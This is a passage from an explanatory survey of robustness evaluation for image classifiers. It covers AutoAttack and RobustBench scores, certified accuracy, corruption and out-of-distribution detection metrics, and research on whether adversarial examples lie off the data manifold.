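Each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the previous ones, so a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using just one attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face-recognition network with a defence meant to keep its training data private. The network classified 95.0% of unmodified pictures correctly. Square Attack alone left its accuracy at 88.8%, FAB left 16.9% and each version of PGD left 0.9%. No picture survived all four, so its robust accuracy was 0%.

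AutoAttack, however, is not tailored to the defence it tests. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence should be tested with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed specifically to defeat it, and that results from any other kind are "of very limited utility". Adaptive attacks are hard to use for a leaderboard, because they take time to design and two people may design them differently.

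### RobustBench and its leading scores

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when classifying, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often make standard attacks fail without removing the nearby errors. They run AutoAttack on the remaining models themselves, flag results that look unreliable, and invite others to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy any attack has produced.

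Ranked by the lowest known accuracy, the leading models are:

| Pictures | Distance and ε | Accuracy on unmodified pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is also on RobustBench, with a score of 44.04%, so the best L-infinity score has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2018. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled recently. The newest of its 98 CIFAR-10 models for L-infinity dated from 2024 when Bunzel catalogued them in *VanillaBench* (2026). Researchers still rely on RobustBench, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the reference benchmark and AutoAttack the standard tool.

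Models sometimes rank differently in the two accuracy columns. MeanSparse, a method that flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on CIFAR-10. But the flattening step has no useful gradient. An attack that replaces that step with a smooth function when computing gradients lowers the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores and calls MeanSparse the most robust model. Another entry, which has a component designed to settle into stable states, drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers also use adversarial examples made for the network it builds on.

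A two-point drop is small but larger than the gap between first and second place. A better attack could also lower the 73.71% figure. The figure held up under AutoAttack, which is decent evidence that it is accurate for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but much weaker evidence for an unusual design.

### What a certificate adds

A *certificate* is a proof that no change within ε to a particular picture alters the model's answer. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method of tracking the range of each unit's output, for example, can provide one. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the method finds a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since the method can fail to find a certificate even when no adversarial example exists. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due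 to Bayes Errors*, call a verification method "complete" if it finds a certificate whenever no adversarial example exists.

Researchers can bound a network's robust accuracy from above with an attack and from below with a certificate. For one small CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, both for perturbations of up to 8/255. The true value lies between these figures, and no future attack within that limit can bring the measured accuracy below 32.24%. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified pictures correctly. The networks at the top of the leaderboard have no comparable proof, so their listed figures are only upper bounds, and their true robust accuracy could be lower by an unknown amount.

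Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate for one set of examples guarantees nothing about any other example. Certified accuracy on a test set is still an estimate from a sample, and it doesn't measure accuracy on pictures from a different source. A user can compute a certificate for a new picture, but without the true label it proves only that the answer stays the same within the allowed range, and that answer may be wrong.

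### Accuracy on shifted test sets

The simplest way to measure error under covariate shift is to test a model's accuracy on pictures that look different from its training pictures. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Each original has 75 damaged versions, and researchers average accuracy over all of them.

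Suppose a network labels 60 of a picture's 75 versions correctly. The picture then contributes 0.8 to the network's average accuracy. If we applied the rule for robust accuracy to the same versions, the picture would contribute 0, because one error is enough to count it as wrong. A network that labeled 80% of every picture's versions correctly would therefore have an average accuracy of 80% but score 0% under the robust accuracy rule.

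Croce and colleagues report that the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 drops from 76.72% on unmodified ImageNet pictures to 39.48% on ImageNet-C. The accuracy of the leader on their list, a vision transformer called DeiT Base, drops from 81.38% to 67.55%. The pictures in ImageNet-C are fixed, so anyone who repeats the test should get nearly the same result, whereas measured accuracy under attack can fall when someone finds a better way to search for adversarial inputs.

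But the average gives every kind and severity of damage equal weight, and real photos aren't foggy as often as they are blurry. The 67.55% is therefore useful for comparing models but doesn't predict how well a model will do in any particular use. Designers can also tune their models to the 15 kinds of damage. In 2022 Croce and colleagues added a second collection, ImageNet-3DCC, partly because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. It uses the geometry of each scene to create more realistic damage, such as fog that thickens with distance.

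Tests of *natural shift* use pictures from a different real source, such as the new camera-trap sites in Beery and colleagues' study. These pictures have no undamaged originals to compare them with, so accuracy may drop partly because the new pictures are harder.

### Scoring a detector on ten inputs

New classes need a different measurement because the model has no correct label to give. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detector that uses the model's confidence, called the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). It accepts an input if the confidence is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

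Suppose a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs receives ten pictures. Five come from the same source as its training data. Of the other five, two show cartoon dogs, which it happens to label correctly, and three show animals of other species.

| Confidence | Picture | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Cat | Familiar | Right |
| 0.97 | Dog | Familiar | Right |
| 0.96 | Cat | Familiar | Wrong |
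| 0.95 | Cartoon dog | Unfamiliar | Right |
| 0.85 | Dog | Familiar | Right |
| 0.80 | Fox | Unfamiliar | Wrong |
| 0.70 | Cartoon dog | Unfamiliar | Right |
| 0.60 | Cat | Familiar | Right |
| 0.55 | Horse | Unfamiliar | Wrong |
| 0.40 | Frog | Unfamiliar | Wrong |

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area equals the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in which the familiar input has the higher score. Fort and colleagues used this pairwise measure for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

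There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The familiar pictures at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96 each score higher than all five unfamiliar ones. The picture at 0.85 scores higher than four of them, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. That makes 21 correct pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. The *false positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR95, measures performance at a single demanding threshold. In one common version, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it must accept at least 95% of familiar ones. With only five familiar inputs, the detector has to accept all of them, so the threshold can't be above 0.60. It then accepts three of the five unfamiliar pictures, those at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, so the FPR95 is 60%. Li and colleagues used this version when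 they found that detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures.

Other researchers require the detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and count how many familiar ones it rejects. In the example, it has to reject every input scoring up to 0.95, including the familiar pictures at 0.85 and 0.60, so the FPR95 is 2/5 = 40%. The detector and its scores are the same in both cases, so anyone comparing papers has to check which version each one uses.

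Both measures also leave out how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs wrongly rejects 495 of them. If it also rejects 40% of the unfamiliar inputs, or 40, only about one rejection in 13 is correct.

OpenOOD is meant to make out-of-distribution detection results comparable by fixing the familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the classifiers and the code. It reports results separately for unfamiliar classes that are near to the familiar ones and those that are far from them, because an average over both would hide poorer detection of the near classes. Version 1.5, from 2023, extended the tests to ImageNet and to large pretrained models, and no single method was best on all the datasets. OpenOOD doesn't include a standard set of attacks like AutoAttack, so its scores cover only unfamiliar inputs that occur by chance.

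### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The ten pictures can also test *error prediction*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier is right on six pictures and wrong on four, which gives 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.84 for OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on both tasks but treated them as separate problems.

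Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor needs to predict errors, and that OOD detection is a substitute for this. A perfect OOD detector would reject all five unfamiliar pictures in the example. It would catch three of the four errors, but it would miss the misclassified familiar cat and discard two correct answers on cartoon dogs.

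They measured this gap with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution datasets. For each, they made nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets: three of new classes, three of test images that they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three of test images altered by an adversarial attack. They tested two network designs on each of the 27 combinations, for a total of 54 experiments. Because they knew which dataset each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it caught.

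In most experiments with new classes, the most favourable case, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were damaged or attacked. Every rejection of a picture from a new class was justified, because the model can't label such a picture correctly. In the other experiments, the model had labelled many of the rejected pictures correctly. An attacked picture counted as out of distribution even if the attack had failed, so some of those rejections were mistakes only because of how the experiment defined "unfamiliar".

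The 7% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar pictures a test contains. Suppose a model has a natural error of 5% and 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes. It makes 495 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on the new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches the 100 but misses the other 495, which are 83% of all errors. Guérin and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger than their experiments suggest when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

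They also compared six real detectors, including MSP, on both tasks, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who picked a detector by its OOD score could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. Outside-the-Box's share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% when they left out the training pictures that the network had misclassified.

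OOD detection is still useful because error prediction requires labelled inputs like those the model will receive in use, and its results have to be redone for each model, since each makes different errors. For inputs from new classes, OOD detection and error prediction are largely the same task.

### Common measurement mistakes

Counting natural errors as successful attacks mixes up the two kinds of error. In the 50-picture example, Croce and colleagues also ran a plain PGD attack, after which the network was wrong on 21 pictures. Dividing 21 by 50 gives a success rate of 42%. But the network presumably got four of those 21 wrong without any attack, so the attack fooled it on 17 of the remaining 46 pictures, or 37%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified.

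The distortion is much larger on shifted data. Beery and colleagues' network was wrong on 41% of pictures from new sites. If an attack on those pictures gave a reported error of 70%, more than half of that error would be due to the new surroundings. The attack would have fooled the network on 29 of every 59 pictures it had classified correctly, or 49%.

Weak attacks make a network look more robust than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a training method that left a CIFAR-10 network with 51.31% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. At a perturbation limit of 12/255, networks trained with plain FGSM classified 80.23% of unmodified pictures correctly, but AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to zero. An attack with uninformative gradients finds few more errors than random noise does, so its result is close to a measure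 of corruption robustness, even if it is reported as robustness to attack.

*Gradient masking* is the usual name for defences that make gradients useless without removing the errors. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for it, though a defence can pass them all and still be weak. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. Allowing larger changes to the input should never make an attack less successful, and with no limit on their size, every attack should eventually succeed. If random guessing or an attack without gradients finds errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack isn't working properly. They also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes, and warn against testing only with the attack that the model was trained on.

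Too large a perturbation budget creates false failures, because the changed input may no longer have the same correct label as the original. A suitable budget depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues observe that noise of 0.2 per pixel makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, although people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

Tests of distant errors have the same weakness, although it gets less attention. Guérin and colleagues show CIFAR-10 pictures at increasing brightness and ask whether the last, almost white one is still a dog. If people can't tell, a wrong answer is weak evidence against the model. Corruption tests keep the original label at every severity, so they make the same assumption as the corrupted-instance definition, but for much larger changes.

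The last mistake is to test a model on data it was trained on. If a model would classify 60% of a shifted test set correctly, but 20% of the images were in its training data and it has memorised them, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. Training on the same kinds of corruption as the test also inflates measured accuracy, even when the two sets share no images, so Carlini and colleagues advise against training on the transformations used to measure general robustness.

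In OOD detection, this kind of overlap can raise or lower a score. If 10% of the "unfamiliar" pictures actually show known classes in a familiar style, even an ideal detector can't rank them better than chance, and its AUROC is limited to about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With large pretrained models, overlap can raise the score instead. Fort and colleagues reached 96% with a transformer that had first been trained on a large collection of other photographs. If those included the classes that the test treats as unfamiliar, the score partly measures how well the model recognises things it has seen before. Outsiders often can't check this for models trained on pictures from across the internet.

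## Whether small perturbations take an input out of the distribution

Many researchers have argued that a slightly altered test picture no longer comes from the test distribution. In their view, the perturbation changes the pixel values only slightly but moves the picture off the thin region of input space where real pictures lie. The network had no training data outside that region, so its answer is unreliable. Adversarial examples would then be a special case of out-of-distribution inputs. Benchmarks, however, test small perturbations and unfamiliar inputs separately, as if the altered picture still came from the test distribution.

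In one sense, adversarially perturbed inputs are out of distribution by definition, because the term describes a source, and an attacker's search is a different source from the one that produced the test set. Kindermans and Staats point out that the much higher error rate on altered pictures already shows that the two distributions differ. But the distributions would differ even if the original source could have produced every altered picture, so Kindermans and Staats ask whether a perturbation takes an individual picture off the data manifold.

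### The data manifold

The *manifold assumption* is that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, a program might take the letter A in one font and shift, shear, resize and rotate it. Six numbers determine the result: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the size and one for the rotation. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, but all the pictures this program can draw form a curved six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space.

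An input on this surface is *on-manifold*, and any other input is *off-manifold*. The distance from an input $x'$ to the manifold is the distance to the nearest point on it, which is the projection $\pi(x')$:

$$d(x') = \|x' - \pi(x')\|_2$$

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the second is always 0 in real data. If an attacker moves the point (1, 0) to (1.3, 0.4), the change has an L2 size of 0.5. The nearest possible real point is (1.3, 0), so the change has an on-manifold part of 0.3 and an off-manifold part of 0.4, which is the altered point's distance from the manifold. If the attacker had moved the point only along the second coordinate, the nearest possible real point would be the original, and the distance from the manifold would equal the size of the change.

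### Letters from a known generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, sizes and rotations. They attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and stopping as soon as the network's answer changed. For each altered image, they then searched for the closest image that the program that generated the dataset could have drawn, keeping the font and letter fixed.

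The closest picture on the manifold was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the size of the perturbation. This means the perturbations left the manifold almost at right angles. The same was true on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters. The manifold of handwriting is unknown, so the experiment approximated it near each image with a flat surface through 50 similar images. Some EMNIST perturbations are certainly off-manifold, because they change background pixels that are constant in the real data.

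Stutz and colleagues explain the right angle by the loss, which is close to zero all along the manifold in a well-trained network. If the loss doesn't change in any direction along the manifold, its gradient has no component in those directions, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold at a right angle.

The measured angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because random noise also moves an input off a low-dimensional manifold almost at right angles. On average, only 6/784 of the squared length of a random change in 784 dimensions lies along the manifold's six dimensions. The on-manifold part is about 9% of the change's length, and the distance to the manifold is 99.6% of it. The FONTS result establishes that the altered letters are off-manifold, but not that the attack was biased toward off-manifold directions.

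### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors without leaving the manifold. They changed a picture's *latent code*, the numbers from which a generator produces the picture, rather than its pixels, and then generated a new picture from the changed code. For FONTS, they could use the real generator. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces), they trained a separate generator for each class, so that a changed code would still give a picture of the same class.

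A path along the data manifold can lead from one class to another. For example, a handwritten 5 can turn gradually into a 6, and a network that then classifies it as a 6 is right. An *on-manifold adversarial example* must therefore be an altered picture that the network misclassifies and whose most probable true class is still the original one.

On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. Ordinary perturbations look like noise, whereas the on-manifold ones made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

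The strongest evidence that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors comes from varying the amount of training data between 250 and 40,000 images. As more data reduced the test error, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST, while the success rate of the ordinary pixel attack on FONTS hardly changed. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also lowered the test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. We would expect both the drop in on-manifold attack success and the benefit from this training if these examples are simply difficult inputs that the source could have produced.

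### Directions that training ignores

A network's behaviour off the manifold depends partly on its random initial weights. The first layer multiplies each input value by a weight, and a training step changes those weights by a multiple of the training input. If a coordinate is 0 in every training input, training never changes the weights on that coordinate. They keep their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

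*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for data on a flat surface, showing that small adversarial perturbations exist at right angles to it. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large weights during training makes the network more robust in those directions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that gradients in directions off the data manifold stay very close to their initial values. This could produce Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, which fit the training data as well as upright ones.

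Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training actively uses the extra dimensions. They placed two classes in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a three-dimensional box. Their network's decision boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the data, rather than the vertical walls between squares that we might expect. Shallow dimples took it just below one class and just above the other. Such dimples are easier to learn than walls, but they leave every data point a short vertical step from the boundary, and that step does not resemble a move towards the other class.

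For real pictures, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then reconstructs it. They ran one attack that could move in any direction and another that had to move along the approximate manifold. The last column of this table shows how many times larger the restricted attack's changes had to be.

| Pictures | Pixel values | Dimensions of approximate manifold | Ratio for a linear score with random weights | Measured ratio |
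|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

A third attack, which had to stay off the manifold, needed changes only 1% to 3% larger than the unrestricted one, so off-manifold directions are enough for an attacker. But the random-weights column, which is the square root of the number of pixel values divided by the number of manifold dimensions, gives similar ratios. A score that did not depend on the manifold would produce this pattern, because nearly every direction leads off the manifold. Only CIFAR-10 shows a greater off-manifold preference than chance.

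Unused dimensions explain at most part of the problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that networks stay fragile even when researchers remove these dimensions and keep only the directions in which the data vary most. They suggest that some low-variance directions are necessary for the task. For example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird's wings can be shorter than a large insect's, so a classifier also needs to check for a beak. Haldar and colleagues call wing length on-manifold because it varies a lot, and the beak feature off-manifold because it varies little.

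Gradient descent learns slowly from features that vary little. If the beak feature has a tenth of the spread of wing length, the loss curves about a hundredth as much in the beak direction. The higher curvature in the wing-length direction limits the step size, so learning to use the beak takes roughly a hundred times as many steps. If training stops early, the network classifies the data correctly but its boundary is too close to them. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, both much longer training and methods that adjust each step for curvature made networks more robust without any adversarial examples.

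### The Squiggles experiment

Kindermans and Staats wanted a task with a known manifold, almost unlimited data and pictures that people can judge. Their Squiggles dataset contains 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves, which the network classifies by whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a latent code of 1,200 numbers into 100 points along a curve. A program then joins the points, checks for a crossing and draws the picture, so every code has a picture and a label that is correct by construction.

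A ResNet-34, a standard image network, classified 98.75% of 98,304 new drawings correctly after training on 66,355,200 drawings, each used once. The task needs this much data, since training on about 33,000 drawings gave 89.35% accuracy and training on about two million gave 97.95%.

They then ran projected gradient descent on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see. Accuracy fell to 12.86%. To attack on the manifold, they ran the same search on the latent code and recomputed the true label after each attack, as the error-region definition requires. They tried nine budgets, from 0.01875 to 4.8 in latent units. The most damaging budget, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%.

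Latent units and pixel units are not comparable, but that matters little here because none of the nine latent budgets lowered accuracy nearly as much as the pixel attack did. It matters more that the search was imperfect. Above 0.075, larger budgets lowered accuracy less, although a perfect search could always have used a smaller change. Kindermans and Staats explain that large changes often altered the true label or made the drawing easier to classify. The 94.8% accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a search that avoided the true class boundary might find more on-manifold errors.

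They also measured how close each drawing was to the true class boundary, using the smallest latent change they could find that created or removed a crossing. To make the first network's mistakes less likely to distort this search, they guided it with a second network trained on curves from a different formula. 6% of ordinary drawings were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the drawings that the first network misclassified without an attack. In many of those, the crossing is hard to see.

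Errors from the pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than ordinary drawings were, and many showed an obvious crossing. Errors from the latent attack were closer than ordinary drawings but not as close as ordinary mistakes. The on-manifold errors thus resembled test errors in difficulty as well as in number, which agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found by varying the training data.

Finally, Kindermans and Staats retrained the network on drawings with random noise added (standard deviation 0.08 per pixel). They compare this to inflating the manifold like a balloon to include the pictures an attacker would produce. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary.

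The off-manifold account predicts this result, but a simpler possible explanation is that the network had already trained on disturbances comparable in strength to the attack. In a linear model, noise of 0.08 per pixel typically moves the score about half as far as the worst possible L2 change of 0.15. Kindermans and Staats also warn that noise training gets harder as pictures get larger. For drawings of 120 by 120 pixels, they doubled the attack to 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same, and accuracy fell to 88.52%.

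### Photographs have no known manifold

No program can determine whether a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still one that a camera could have taken. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort pictures in different ways and that compression adds its own artifacts. Researchers have to replace the real manifold with a learned one, whose errors can be larger than the perturbations. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder reproduced CIFAR-10 pictures with an average L2 error of 7.88, while their unrestricted attack needed a change of about 0.3. Their experiment can compare directions, but it can't show that a photograph is on the manifold and its altered copy is off it.

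Learned generators also make unrealistic images. Most of the on-manifold examples that Stutz and colleagues made from CelebA faces were not very realistic, so some may lie off the true manifold.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used learned manifolds to argue that on-manifold errors are more important than the off-manifold account implies. An attack that searched a generator's latent codes reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.41%, compared with 5.39% for a pixel attack. For an adversarially trained network, the accuracies were 8.51% and 50.18%. On ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks, however, the pixel attack lowered accuracy slightly more. The comparison also favours the latent-code attack, because its images may differ from the originals by far more than the pixel attack's budget allows.

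Their other test gives both attacks the same L2 budget. They found the directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of each class vary most and least, and let the attack use 500 of one or the other. Accuracy fell to 12% with the 500 high-variance directions and to 22% with the 500 low-variance ones. This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, but their off-manifold attack had 2,944 directions to use and their on-manifold attack had 128. Taken together, the experiments suggest that a typical on-manifold direction is at least as useful to an attacker as a typical off-manifold one, and that off-manifold attacks do better because they have many more directions. (Fixed high-variance directions are only a rough guide to a curved manifold, and 500 is probably too many.)

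The concentric-spheres experiment described earlier, from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), avoids this uncertainty because its data manifold is known. All of its errors lay on that manifold, which shows that adversarial errors can occur there. Kindermans and Staats reply that points on a 500-dimensional sphere are not pictures, so nobody can say whether a change to one is perceptible.

### Projecting inputs back

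If a classifier gets adversarial examples wrong because they are off-manifold, moving them back onto the manifold should correct the errors. A *projection defence* trains a generator on ordinary pictures, searches for the latent code that generates the picture closest to the input, and passes that picture to the classifier instead. On FONTS, projection would nearly always recover the original letter. But Stutz and colleagues had the true generator and supplied it with the correct letter and font, neither of which would be available to a real defence.

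Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated two early defences based on generative models, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Kindermans and Staats attribute the failures to the quality of the learned manifold and think that projecting inputs onto the manifold is a sound idea. Their results partly support this, since few errors remained when they confined the attack to the true manifold. But even a perfect projection would leave those errors in place. With an imperfect projection, there are also images that the generator can produce and the classifier gets wrong, and real images that the generator can't produce.

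Newer defences use *diffusion models*, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. One, DiffPure, adds noise to an input to drown out any perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to clean it. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 89.02% without an attack and 70.64% under AutoAttack. They also mention a continuing debate about whether standard attacks test such defences properly. DiffPure's random noise would exclude it from RobustBench for the same reason.

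### Tests with newer generators

Lorenz and colleagues used a diffusion model to detect adversarial examples instead of repairing them. They ran the model backwards to turn each picture into noise, then forwards to reconstruct it. They trained a separate network to tell reconstructions of attacked pictures from those of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, this network was right 97.4% of the time for AutoAttack and 95.4% for PGD. On ImageNet, when given pairs of one attacked and one ordinary picture, it ranked more than 98% of them correctly for nearly every attack.

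They call this compelling evidence that adversarial examples lie off the model's learned manifold. It is good evidence that attacked and ordinary pictures have different distributions, but a detector trained on both could instead learn features specific to particular attacks. The detector did poorly on attacks missing from its training data, which would be surprising if it had learned to recognise the manifold itself.

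Whether an input is out of distribution depends on which distribution it is compared with. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes a diffusion model trained on 51,918 adversarial MNIST digits with their original labels. The model then generated 1,000 new digits, without any search for an error near a particular digit, and a classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one. The adversarial digits evidently had enough in common for the model to learn them as a distribution of their own, and new digits of this type are in distribution relative to it.

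Generators can also produce errors that look natural, but the true label is then harder to control. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the boundary between the intended class and another one, and produces pictures that fool many classifiers. It keeps the steering weak because stronger steering sometimes puts the other class into the picture, and a classifier that names that class might then be correct.

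Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare the manifold of real pictures with the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample this region, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident in, say, "cat". They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the *participation ratio*:

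$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. Samples that vary equally in three directions and in no others have a ratio of 3. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class had a ratio of about 10, and another method estimated their dimension at about 20. The samples that an undefended network confidently assigned to one class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that such a region fills so much of the input space that any picture is close to it.

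Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and static had to be changed more before those networks classified it confidently. The method itself produces part of this pattern. If a network confidently classifies static as a cat after only a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure static, which varies in every direction, so the ratio must be high. The most robust networks are more informative. Their average ratio was still about 250, but in the few classes with the lowest ratios, some samples that began as static became recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

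### Near and out of distribution at once

Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the data source, so being near a real input under some distance measure doesn't guarantee that it is in distribution. If someone slightly brightens a corner pixel that is black in every real EMNIST digit, the result is very near a real digit, but the source could never have produced it. A new digit in someone else's handwriting may be much further from every training picture and still be in distribution. Most adversarial examples for undefended networks also seem to be near a real input but out of distribution, although researchers can check this only on datasets with a known generator. On-manifold adversarial examples are near a real input and also in distribution.

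Whether an input is in the distribution also depends on the training data. A Squiggles drawing with a perturbation of 0.15 is off-manifold for the network trained on clean drawings but inside the distribution for the network trained on noisy ones. Training on noisy drawings removes most of the errors, but the search still finds many more of the remaining ones than random noise of the same size does, even though both kinds of change are equally probable under the noisy training distribution.

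A network can still classify an off-manifold input correctly. Random noise moves an image about as far off a thin manifold as an attack of the same size, yet Szegedy and colleagues' digit network made hardly any extra mistakes on noisy digits.

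## The argument that both kinds of error have one cause

A classifier trained on clean photographs makes more mistakes on photographs with added random noise. The noisy photographs come from a new distribution but keep their labels, so these mistakes are out-of-distribution errors under covariate shift. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors and adversarial errors are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". On this view, if a network gets even 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, we should expect an error very close to the clean image, without assuming that the decision boundary has a strange shape.

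### From errors in noise to an error nearby

The argument has three premises:

1. *Noise keeps the label.* A noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog, so any other answer is wrong.
2. *The network errs in noise.* It misclassifies some share μ of the noisy copies of an image that it gets right when clean.
3. *Near the image, the error set looks like a half-space.* A half-space is everything on one side of a flat surface.

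Corruption tests already assume that noise doesn't change an image's correct label, which is a safe assumption for moderate noise. In experiments, networks misclassify noisy images even after training on noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15 added to each pixel value. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Such errors affect many images, not just a few hard ones. For about 40% of the test images, a network they trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies.

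The half-space premise turns an error rate into a distance. Suppose the flat boundary lies at an L2 distance $d$ from the clean image. Noise moves the image in all 3,072 dimensions, but only its movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. That part of the noise follows a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that $Z$ falls below $t$, the error rate in noise is

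$$\mu = \mathbb{P}[\sigma Z > d] = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the input. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of σ√n, which is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. So if 1% of random changes of size 5.54 cause an error, a well-chosen change about 24 times smaller also causes one.

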